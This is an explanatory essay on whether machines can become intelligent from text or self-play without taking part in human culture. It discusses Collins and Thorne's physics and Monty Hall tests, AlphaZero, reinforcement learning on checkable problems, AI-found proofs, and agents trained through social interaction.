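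Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, tried out two questions that required a specialist's judgement. The first was whether detectors like LIGO's could pick up a symmetrical "breathing" wave, which would make a ring of particles grow and shrink without changing its shape. An ordinary gravitational wave stretches space in one direction while squeezing it in another, and the detector compares the lengths of two arms at right angles. A breathing wave from directly overhead would change both arms equally, leaving no difference to measure. From most other directions, it would change the arms by different amounts, so the detector could in principle pick it up.

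Most of the models gave bland descriptions of how the detectors work. Some answered that such a wave would be undetectable, and others made what Collins and colleagues call bizarre suggestions. The answers didn't seem to take into account that nobody can turn a detector with arms several kilometres long, or that physicists don't know in advance when a wave will arrive or where it will come from. People who work with the detectors every day would hardly need to state either fact.

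The second prompt stated that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling towards each other, and requested a write-up of the finding for a physics journal. The finding is impossible for two reasons. A neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and only one or two of the models identified this problem. Heavier systems also produce lower frequencies, and a black hole this large would make the frequency too low for LIGO's method of identifying such pairs, which none of the models identified as a problem.

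These results show that fluency in physics did not give the models a physicist's sense of what is possible, but they are weak evidence about what caused the failure. The second prompt presented the discovery as a fact and asked for help writing it up, so a model might have worked from a premise that it would have questioned if asked about it directly. Collins and colleagues also report no answers from physicists, or from students who had only read about the subject. The maximum mass of a neutron star is in textbooks, so a model that misses it can't have failed because the information exists only in conversation.

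The article doesn't name the models in these trials, so it's hard to say how newer ones compare. Anyone can put both questions to a current model, but the answers are now in print, so a correct reply would prove less than before. The same article reports better results on established science. Two experts marked answers about gravitational waves from ordinary ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.1, and gave them between 6 and 10 out of 10, though the team could easily get much worse answers by giving it fringe papers.

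### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne think models also seem to improve because people discuss a problem until the answer is in the written record, and then models absorb it or developers insert it. Their example is the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. The first choice is right one time in three, so switching wins the car two times in three.

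In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right, and Collins and Thorne presume that they had picked up the discussion of Fraser's puzzle or that somebody had corrected them. But Collins then tried a version in which the doors were opaque and the goats defecated on their way in. ChatGPT handled this perfectly, and he and Thorne admit that they don't know how. Nobody is likely to have discussed that version online already. The obvious explanation is that the model had learned something general about clues to where the car is.

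For a new test, Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse. In late April 2025, they asked 20 models and model versions, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3, whether the contestant should switch. All 20 recommended switching. Claude mentioned the world's limited resources but said that the mathematics stayed the same. Collins and Thorne also counted answers from ten people, all of whom considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. One of them wanted to switch to the open box because it was certain to contain a goat.

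The difference is striking, but the comparison was not quite even. The researchers explained the original problem to the people just before asking about the new version, which may have drawn their attention to the change. They also excluded four replies, including one that matched the models' answer, "yes", because it came without an explanation. The people also did not do better on the whole problem, since two of the ten thought the remaining boxes were equally likely to hold the car.

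Collins and Thorne expect later models to solve the puzzle within a year or two, once people have discussed it. This makes their explanation hard to test, because they could cite either a later success or a later failure as support. A fairer test would compare older and newer models on new, unpublished puzzles. If the newer models did better, written discussion of those puzzles couldn't be the reason.

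Collins and Thorne also write that models fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question. This claim is too strong, because AI systems have now solved open problems in mathematics whose solutions nobody had written down. Collins and Thorne make an exception for "hypernormal" sciences, in which everybody agrees on the methods and progress consists of solving set puzzles. They could count mathematics as one of these, but then the limit on learning from text would apply only to fields where experts still disagree about what counts as a good answer.

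### What words already contain

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, who defended the importance of language for human thought, are much more optimistic about learning from text. They point out that many generations shaped each language, keeping the distinctions that proved useful. Each word summarizes something that people once had to work out. A child who learns the word "debt" does not have to invent the idea of owing, and learns it already connected to lending, interest and late payment. They argue that any sufficiently powerful learner, human or machine, that takes in enough language will recover much of the structure of the world it describes.

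Prediction can force a model to do this. For example, a sentence might begin "The landlord kept the deposit because". To give high probabilities to sensible endings, such as damage to the carpet, a model has to represent something about tenancies. Memorised phrases help with common sentences, but there are far too many possible sentences for a model to have seen them all. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild draws a similar conclusion from language models' success at reasoning. He thinks language makes reasoning manageable because it describes situations abstractly and briefly. A picture of an unpaid debt would contain a lot of irrelevant detail and might not show the debt at all.

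The early laser illustrates their point. For a while, a newcomer had to visit a laboratory to learn where the capacitor went. Once physicists described the problem in terms of inductance, a reader could work out where to put it and apply the same idea to other apparatus. So a written record can include both its writers' habits and the concepts that explain why those habits work. But the example also supports Collins, since a model that learned only from text could not have got that laser to work before somebody wrote the explanation down, unless it worked out the physics itself.

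The argument from words is therefore strongest for the very large amount that a culture has already put into language. It does not show that text contains everything, since people seldom write down what everyone around them knows, such as the fact that nobody can turn LIGO round. Models can often infer such things from what people do write, and their success with trophies and suitcases suggests they have become better at it.

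### Libraries, playpens and promises

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. Some researchers hold intermediate positions, accepting that models get a great deal from text but denying that this makes them members of the community that wrote it.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and their colleagues call large models "cultural and social technologies", like writing, print and libraries, which let people use information that others have gathered. A library contains far more than any of its readers knows, but we don't consider it a member of the community. The comparison explains how a model can pass on so much culture without living in one. It fits a model that summarises what people have written better than it fits one that spends a day fixing a program, running it, and changing its approach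 when a test fails, because a library cannot do anything similar. A system can also be both a technology and a learner, so calling it a technology doesn't settle what it has learned.

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum thinks that language alone is not enough. He has long argued that children start with a working sense of how objects move and what people want, and that language builds on this. A baby learns the word "fall" well after learning that a pushed cup falls. This agrees with the evidence that infants keep track of objects before they can speak. His objection differs from Collins's because he thinks the learner lacks a model of the physical and mental world, which a machine might get from video or a simulator without meeting anybody. If Lupyan and his colleagues are right, a machine might also recover much of that model from text. They and Tenenbaum disagree partly about how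 much a learner can infer from descriptions.

A third position, argued in 2026, is that language models take part in what Wittgenstein called language games without being accountable in them. Language games are activities carried out partly in words, such as giving orders, telling jokes or making promises. Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a passenger a refund. The passenger can rely on the promise, complain if no money arrives, and get an apology from the chatbot, but the airline has to pay. In Brandom's terms, the chatbot has made a move that normally commits the speaker, but the airline has the commitment.

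This is more accurate than saying that models only imitate conversation, since the passenger does have a promise to rely on. It also fits the constitutive claim better than the participation claim. Accountability may be part of what it is to mean a promise, but the chatbot doesn't need it to explain the airline's refund policy correctly. The argument is less clear for statements than for promises. A user can challenge what a model has said, and the model can give a reason or withdraw the statement, which is much of what Brandom requires of a speaker. But the model usually stops being answerable when the conversation ends.

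### What a participant gets

The laser builder, the physicist and the passenger each show something that people get from taking part in a community but cannot get from a written record alone.

Correction is the part of joining a community that language models have most of. Nobody responds to them during pretraining, but people and automatic checks judge their answers in post-training, and users correct them after release. A newcomer to a laboratory also has the same colleagues watching them over months and noticing which mistakes recur. A user's correction usually affects only the current conversation, unless the system stores a note about it or the developer later uses it for training.

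Continuous updating has improved considerably since Collins complained about it. The ChatGPT he examined in 2023 had learned nothing from after 2021 and retained nothing from a conversation once it ended. When one of his referees objected that newer models kept themselves up to date, he replied that he would like to know how. Many systems now search the web and keep notes from earlier conversations, although their weights generally stay the same between versions. Searching the web gives them access to new papers, but not to readers' unrecorded conversations about them.

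Current systems have something at stake only in the limited sense that a bad answer during training changes their weights. After release, a model that recommends a worthless paper loses nothing, while a physicist who does so may lose a month's work and some of her colleagues' respect. This difference may matter less for performance than it seems, because stakes give people a reason to be careful, and developers can train a model to check its work without giving it a reputation to protect.

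Commitments are the clearest gap between a model and a member of a community. A model can keep a list of what it has agreed to do and work through it for hours, so it can behave as if it had commitments. But the people who use or supply the model answer for its failures, and they would still do so if it performed better, unless companies and courts began to treat it differently.

Whether taking part would make a model better at physics remains unsettled. Collins and Thorne now think that a model able to handle speech could in principle sit among gravitational-wave physicists and learn from their talk, as Collins did, though like him it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They also suggest using language models for experiments on socialisation that would be unethical to run on people. One such experiment would let one copy of a model attend a research group's meetings for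 a year and give another copy only the group's papers. The physicists could then question both without knowing which was which.

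## Can a machine become intelligent without human culture, or go beyond it?

A language model trained only on the physicists' papers would still have learned from a great deal of human culture, so it could not show what a machine can do without any. The best evidence for that comes from board games. In 2017 Google's London laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, without using any human games. It beat the leading programs at all three.

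People have played Go for more than 2,000 years and have built up standard openings, proverbs and commentaries that no single player could have invented. AlphaZero became an expert at Go without learning from this cumulative culture, so expert skill at the game does not have to come from it.

### How a program learns by playing itself

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability *p* for each legal move and a number *v*, its estimate of the final result, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. The weights are random at first, so both are worthless. Training then goes through a cycle:

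1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 800 short simulations of how play might continue, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that it has seldom tried.
2. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than *p*, because they come from looking ahead. The program uses them to choose its move.
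3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, *z*.
4. The training program adjusts the weights to bring *v* closer to *z* and *p* closer to π. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, it tries to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

5. The program plays again with the improved network, which makes the next search better too.

The moves in the first games are almost random, but some games still have a winner, which gives the network something to learn from. To learn chess, the program played 44 million games against itself in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program, it won 155 and lost 6.

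DeepMind had tested the value of human examples directly with a predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) compares it with a second network of the same design that learned from records of expert games. The second network predicted experts' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the openings that professionals use, and later replaced some of them with its own variations.

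People have since learned some of what these programs found. In *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) picked out chess positions that illustrated ideas AlphaZero used and human players generally did not. Four top grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in these positions and then did better on new positions of the same kind. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

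### What people still supplied

People gave AlphaZero the game, a reward for winning and a perfect simulator, since the rules of chess are enough to compute the exact position after any move. Engineers also chose the search method and a network suited to a square board. Go is a product of culture, and players presumably kept playing it because it rewards skill. But none of this help included advice on how to play well. A child with a rule book and no opponent gets roughly the same help. AlphaZero seems to have acquired its skill without enculturation, but in a small environment that people had built.

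Most tasks in life have no complete set of rules. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, agree that trial and error can find new solutions, but point out that it takes a huge number of attempts and depends on a well-specified reward. A robot may also have 200 or 300 ways to move its joints, and the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of ways to move. Yet children learn to walk largely by trial and error, without first imitating adults. Inherited traits may make this easier, because blurred sight and muscles that work in groups leave babies with fewer possibilities to explore. Evolution may therefore do some of the narrowing for babies that engineers do for a program.

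A learner that plays only itself can also miss weaknesses in its play that more varied opponents would reveal. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that learned mainly by self-play. The opponent won over 97 per cent of games by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. It otherwise played poorly, and a strong amateur learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo. Systems that learn from people have blind spots too, but the result is a good reason to want opponents who think differently.

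### Practising on problems with checkable answers

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied a similar idea to reasoning. Its model R1-Zero practised on mathematics and programming problems, with no worked solutions to imitate in this phase. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers. A program checked them, giving each a reward *r*, and then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

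score = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are right and each right answer earns 1, the right answers score about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The training program then makes the high-scoring answers more probable. During training, R1-Zero began to write longer solutions and went back to check steps more often. Its success rate on a 2024 American competition for strong school mathematicians rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

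People had still written the problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, describes a system in which one model both sets problems and solves them. The model writes a short program and an input for it, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model is then given two of the three and has to work out the third. It gets no reward for setting a problem that it always or never solves. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so it is highest for the hardest problems the model can sometimes solve. One version, which started from a single trivial program, did slightly better on average in mathematics and coding tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

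| System | Human examples it learned from | Source of the problems | What decided the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | None | Games against itself | The rules of the game |
| R1-Zero | Pretraining text | People | Known answers and software tests |
| Absolute Zero | Pretraining text | The model | Running the program |

The "zero" in the last two names refers only to the final phase of training. Both systems began with a model that had already learned from trillions of words and pieces of computer code, so they are much weaker counterexamples than AlphaZero.

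Pretraining matters here because a system can learn from rewards only if it sometimes earns one. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces would have one chance in 10^15 of writing any particular three-piece sequence. It would almost never produce a correct answer, whereas two players making random moves will sometimes finish a game with a winner. Pretraining on human text makes correct answers common enough for the system to learn from rewards.

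Some experiments suggest that the rewards mostly brought out what pretraining had already taught. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised one model's score on a mathematics test by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other families, so the improvement probably depended on habits the first model had learned in pretraining. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with rewards solved more problems at the first attempt, but that the original models solved more when both had a great many attempts. However, Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that a model trained for much longer solved problems that the original model never solved, no matter how many attempts it had. So practice may add new abilities, but none of these experiments shows a machine learning to reason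 without human text.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think the next large advances will come from machines' own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that good human data is running out and that a system that only imitates people cannot discover what people do not know. They say a machine trained 5,000 years ago on human thought might have explained physics through spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get further, each would have had to make predictions, run experiments and revise its theories.

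Silver and Sutton want machines to learn continuously over months or years and to act in the world as well as converse. They also want machines to get rewards from measurable results and to reason in ways that need not resemble human thought. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep rather than from a rater's opinion of its advice. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more.

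As of late 2026, developers have acted on only part of this proposal. Silver has left Google DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue it. Rewards for checkable results are now a standard part of training language models, though they usually come after pretraining on human text. Continuous learning is further off, since models' weights still seldom change after release. Dupoux and colleagues complain that engineers still choose the data, design the rewards and decide when each kind of training should begin. They propose a system with one part that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a third that decides when to use each. The system is so far only a design, with no results.

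*Limits to Learning*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, argues the opposing case that what we call intelligence depends mainly on data, that people inherit most of their data from culture, and that no single learner can gather enough experience to get far beyond its society. On this view, AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of Go players in days because self-play gave it practically unlimited data, which is not available in the rest of the world. Engineers had to lose many rockets before one reached the moon, for example, and a cleverer engineer would still have had to lose some.

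The essay goes too far in concluding that humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence. Kanzi had years of human company and still stopped at a toddler's grammar, so the learner matters as well as the data. But the essay's main point is hard to dismiss. Silver and Sutton accept much of it, since they also believe new knowledge comes from trying things, though they are more optimistic about how fast a machine can do so. A program can attempt a million proofs overnight, but testing a drug that takes five years to work will take at least five years.

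### A conjecture that fell in October

In mathematics, as in Go, a computer can check an attempt with little computation. Lean, a programming language for proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. In 2026 AI systems used such tools to settle many questions that people had left open, including whether one of the main assumptions of theoretical computer science is true.

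The assumption concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays at home, or Cara comes", and the task is to decide whether any guest list satisfies every condition. With *n* guests there are 2^n possible lists. Clever methods avoid trying them all, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method still needs at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c > 0. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and researchers then used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

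Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves the hypothesis by giving a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. An internal version of Claude, the company's language model, found the core of the method on 16 October with "no human input", after writing 14 million tokens, or very roughly ten million words. Researchers then worked with Claude to make the paper clearer. A model at OpenAI independently found a similar result at about the same time.

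Most experts assumed the hypothesis was true, and the literature these models learned from had relied on it for a quarter of a century, yet the models proved it wrong. This is good evidence that a system which has learned from human records can go beyond them. It is not evidence that the system could have done so without those records, since people invented the problem, the notion of an algorithm and the standards of proof. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including several on octonions, a number system with eight dimensions. The models resemble the man Turing described in 1948, who absorbs other people's techniques for years and then makes a few discoveries of his own. Two companies' models reached the result at almost the same time, which also suggests that human mathematics had brought it within reach.

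Other people then learned from the discovery. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that two researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A month later, Cook described a still simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). The discovery has no direct practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

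Human guidance varies between results. In earlier work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. In a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and improved a bound, though it did not prove the hypothesis. So *Limits to Learning* is right that discovery takes many failures, but in mathematics a machine can get through them in days.

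In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released the full proof, about 17 million lines of Lean code that he had produced with Claude. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis, but experts could not follow Alpöge's short outline of the argument.

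Sceptics can still say that these systems recombine human techniques rather than invent new ones. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that AI won't find on its own the techniques needed to settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. But he admits that he did not foresee how soon AI would find proofs at all. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that when OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, its AI had solved under a tenth of those it was given. That is a real limit, but no human mathematician has a comparable success rate on open problems across so many fields. And if Einstein's theories were new combinations of ideas from his culture, as *Limits to Learning* maintains, then being limited to recombination does not distinguish machines from people.

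It is less clear how far success in mathematics will carry over to other subjects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that the same methods should work for anything "you can definitely test". If he is right, success in other subjects will depend largely on whether a task has a quick and reliable test. Deciding whether a fringe physics paper deserves a week's attention has no such test, and the judgement of an experienced community may still be the best guide available.

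The proofs also neither strengthen nor weaken the constitutive claim much. The mathematician David Holmes told Quanta that authors traditionally have the idea, take responsibility for the work and answer questions about it, and that a language model can't fill all these roles. Hexagon, the website that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and disclose how much of it they understand. The label on the 3-SAT paper is "some parts". A defender of the constitutive claim could argue that the mathematical community makes the result count as knowledge, but Lean would reject a faulty step whether or not a mathematician was checking it.

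### Training with and without language

None of these cases separates the effect of language on a machine's abilities from the effects of its design, its other data and the amount of training. Lupyan and colleagues propose testing this directly by training some networks on language and others only on data without language, then comparing them on the same tasks in a form that needs no words. They predict that the networks trained without language could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle with analogies, understanding other minds, and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival.

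Some experiments from 2025 come close to parts of this test. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido and colleagues studied a network that had learned to predict missing parts of videos, with no text. They showed it pairs of clips, one of them physically impossible (an object might vanish behind a screen, for example), and measured which clip it predicted worse. On one set of clips, this was the impossible one 98 per cent of the time, while models that answered in words did little better than chance. This fits the first half of the prediction, since infants and many animals also expect objects to persist. But the systems differed in much more than language, including how they gave their answers.

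A result on analogies is less favourable to Lupyan and colleagues. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained a tiny network, without language, on puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The network solved 45 per cent of one set, more than several large language models of the time. However, it was trained on many altered copies of the puzzles and could do nothing else, and language models have since scored far higher. The result shows that a network can learn one kind of analogy without language, but it does not contradict the prediction about a wide range of skills.

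In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan, Tong and colleagues made the comparison with the most closely matched training data. They trained networks on the same two billion images, with or without captions. As the networks grew, those trained without captions caught up, on average, when used to help answer questions about pictures. But the questions were in words, and a language model answered them using the image network's output. Many of the images also contained writing, and training on pictures with more writing made the networks better at reading charts.

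Kean and colleagues (2026) found that people with severe aphasia did normally on logic tasks, which also bears on the prediction about reasoning. But like the three men who could still do arithmetic, these people grew up with a language, so networks trained without one would be a better test of the prediction.

Even a perfect version of that comparison would test language rather than culture. Videos without words still show people cooking, driving and queuing for buses, surrounded by things that earlier generations designed. If a network learned to reason as people do by watching these videos, it might have learned part of this from human culture. To leave culture out, researchers would have to train the network on something like forests, weather and animals, or in a simulated world with no people, and then find a fair way to test it on skills that humans care about.

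## How have machines been trained through social interaction?

Some researchers have tried to bring machines up inside human culture, much as Turing proposed for his child machine. Edmonds and Gershenson (2012) argued in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* that a machine would need "a considerable period of acculturation" in a human society to pass the test. A Turing test gets harder the longer it lasts, because the judge can return to earlier topics and check whether the answers fit together. Edmonds and Gershenson also accepted the hypothesis that human brains evolved mainly for living in groups whose shared knowledge lets people survive in places as different as the tundra and the Kalahari. If so, the ability to solve puzzles is a by-product of social intelligence, and engineers can't build a reasoner first and add culture afterwards.

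Edmonds and Gershenson also considered a shortcut, in which engineers let one machine absorb a culture and then copy the result into a machine that no longer learns. They thought the copy might pass a short test but would fail a long one, because it would have to learn from the conversation itself. They compared it to a person with a memory disorder who remembers everything up to a certain date but can't form new memories, and who seems normal for the first few minutes.

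A language model with fixed weights is roughly this kind of copy, although it can use earlier parts of a conversation and may save notes for the next one.

Part of Edmonds and Gershenson's argument is mathematical. A table could record, for each of the first *n* computer programs and each of *n* inputs, whether the program ever stops. No program can take any *n* and print the correct table, because that would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. But a learner can fill the table with "no", run every program on every input for longer and longer, and change an entry to "yes" whenever a program stops. The table will eventually be right, although nobody can tell when. They conclude that learning is different from computation, but the proof depends on their requirement that a computation must finish. The learner is an ordinary program that never stops, so any computer could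 run it, and the result does not show that a machine needs social interaction.

The case for acculturation therefore depends on the claim about social intelligence. That claim is a good reason to doubt the intelligence of a machine whose engineers wrote in everything it knows, but a weaker reason to doubt that of a machine that has absorbed a culture from text.

The roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer makes a related argument in an interview (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021, *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche*). He says human societies differ from those of ants, which also have a rich social life, because humans keep inventing things and passing them on. A child therefore has to keep learning new rules from other people. He complained that few of the standard tests for reinforcement learning involved any social interaction. His argument is about human-like intelligence, and he accepts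 that animals with little social life can be extremely intelligent in their own surroundings.

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015), an early plan from three Facebook researchers, proposed training a machine in a "kindergarten", a simulated world made entirely of text. A scripted teacher would set tasks and reward the learner only when its answer exactly matched one on a short list. The learner would pick up very little English this way, but it was supposed to become good at learning, so that people could then teach it the rest. Language models have followed nearly the opposite order, learning English from text before people began correcting them.

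Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, still see promise in social training, especially for robots. They note that a footballer learns to pass among teammates who are ready to receive the ball, and they suggest that a machine that learned alongside people might come to share their expectations. They also say that such training is largely unexplored and that nobody has established whether it works.

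### From talking with others to thinking alone

Vygotsky held that conversation becomes thought, and that many of a person's highest abilities begin as something two people do together. Suppose a father helps his daughter finish a jigsaw she couldn't do alone by telling her to find the corner pieces first. Later she gives herself the same advice aloud, and later still she thinks it without speaking.

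*Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) proposes building machines on this model. "Autotelic" agents set their own goals. Earlier ones mostly explored the physical world alone, and their goals were often to reproduce a situation they had already met, such as a particular image. A sentence can describe something that has never happened, so language should let an agent set more ambitious goals. In these agents, inner speech means that part of the program generates the descriptions, plans or suggestions a partner used to supply.

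Colas and colleagues argue that agents could not learn human norms and customs in isolation. But they propose that agents consult language models as rough stand-ins for a culture, which would give them much of its content without contact with its members. They warn that a culture can mislead its members, as when support for an Earth-centred universe delayed acceptance of the Sun-centred one. An agent should therefore test by experiment what it learns from others.

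### How one such agent learns

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, had already built an agent of this type, called IMAGINE. It lives in a flat simulated world with three objects at a time, which might be a dog, a cactus and a sofa. It can move about, pick things up, and make animals grow by bringing them food or water. Plants grow only with water. A simple program plays the part of a parent, which the researchers call the social partner. The agent begins with no language, and nobody gives it rewards. Its training repeats the following steps:

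1. The agent picks a goal in the form of a sentence, such as "grasp red cat". At the very start it knows no sentences and picks a random target.
2. The partner sets out the objects the goal requires, along with some distractions.
3. The agent acts and stores a record of what happened.
4. The partner describes what the agent achieved, whether or not this was the goal. Each description becomes a goal that the agent can choose later.
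5. The agent learns to judge whether a sentence is true of a scene. The partner's descriptions serve as true examples, and known sentences that the partner left out serve as false ones.
6. The agent makes up new goals by swapping words. After "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so "grasp green tree" suggests "grow green tree".
7. The agent practises both kinds of goal and rewards itself using the judgement it learned in step 5.

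The fifth step is the closest to Vygotsky's idea, because the agent takes over the partner's job of saying what has happened. The agent succeeded about 95 per cent of the time at goals the partner had described. At goals the partner never mentioned, it succeeded 76 per cent of the time if it made up its own goals and 51 per cent if it did not. For example, the partner never said that plants could grow, and at first the agent brought them food as often as water, as it did with animals. Once it began setting itself the goal of growing plants, it brought them water more often, although it also tried to feed the furniture.

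Both of these agents always had the partner, so the difference between them shows the effect of making up goals, not of having a partner. The agents could not be compared with one that had no partner, because it would never have heard a sentence. Colas and colleagues did vary how often the partner was present. When the partner was there in a random tenth of the episodes, the agent that made up goals did about as well as the agent that always had a partner but made up no goals. It did better still when all the partner's help came in the first tenth of training.

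*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), a later discussion of IMAGINE, observes that the partner only describes what the agent does and never pushes it towards a particular goal, but adds that the partner still guides the agent by choosing what to describe. A fixed set of descriptions could not have replaced the partner, because the descriptions had to fit what the agent had just done. But any accurate labelling program could have, and the partner was in fact such a program. The gain came from well-timed data about the agent's own behaviour. Receiving such data in a world with only 256 achievable goals is very different from taking part in a community.

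### Asking strangers about their photographs

Real people are harder to learn from, since they can ignore the learner. Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this on Instagram in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*. Their agent posted questions under people's pictures, such as "What type of flowers are those?", and used the replies to train a model that answers questions about images. Every question began with a disclosure that it came from a computer science research project.

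The agent had to learn what to ask as well as what the pictures showed. Its reward combined the two aims:

reward = α × (chance of getting an informative reply) + (1 − α) × (uncertainty about the answer)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two parts. The first part favours questions of a kind people had answered before, and the second favours questions about things the model could not yet recognise.

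Over eight months the agent asked 236,000 questions and received about 70,000 informative replies. Its response rate rose from 22 to 33 per cent, close to the 37 per cent that people achieved when they rewrote its questions to get more answers. The image model's accuracy on a separate test rose from 18 to 39 per cent.

Krishna and colleagues ran three other agents for comparison. The first was optimised only to reduce its own uncertainty and asked long, difficult questions, such as whether some tools were for left-handed or right-handed people. Its response rate ended at about 12 per cent, and its image model levelled off at 31 per cent accuracy. The second was optimised only to get replies. It got the most, but it kept asking about colours and the time of day, and its image model didn't improve. The third had to compose questions from the whole vocabulary and gradually began producing nonsense.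 The researchers stopped it when its response rate fell to 6 per cent.

The successful agent got further than the agent that pursued only uncertainty because far more people answered it, although it did not learn more from each reply. Participation helped the agent collect more data by adjusting to what people on the network were willing to answer.

In a further comparison, training on the same number of labels from existing image collections raised accuracy only from 11 to 17 per cent. However, the agent's training pictures and the test pictures both came from social media, so much of the agent's advantage may come from practising on similar pictures rather than from learning from people. Once the replies existed, another model could also have learned from them without asking anyone questions.

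### Following an expert

People also learn by watching someone who knows what to do. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained agents at Google DeepMind to do this in a simulated landscape of hills and obstacles. The agent earns a point for each coloured sphere it enters in the right order and loses a point for each mistake. The order changes between episodes, and nobody tells the agent what it is. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve.

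During training, an expert program with access to the order was present only some of the time. The agent had a memory and was also trained to predict where the expert was, which made it track the expert. The worlds became harder as the agent improved.

An agent that trained without an expert scored zero, because it lost so many points by guessing that it learned to avoid the spheres. Agents that trained with an expert first learned to follow it, then to remember the route and continue after the expert left. Agents did less well when the expert was always present, because they never needed to remember anything. The best agents kept scoring well for several times as long as the demonstration had lasted.

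To check that the agent was copying, Bhoopchand and colleagues used the design of the rake experiment with children and chimpanzees. Each order of spheres also works in reverse, so the expert could demonstrate either direction. In 1,000 trials, the agent always went round in the direction it had seen. It also copied an expert that took a wrong route, and kept to that route after the expert had gone. The researchers attribute this to training with experts that were nearly always right.

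In a simple world with four spheres, agents that had learned to follow an expert and remember what it did began to work out the order by trial and error, even when no expert had appeared. They then used the order slightly more efficiently than the expert did. The agent that learned alone never did this. The result resembles the developmental claim, since the agent needed an expert while it was learning but could later do without one.

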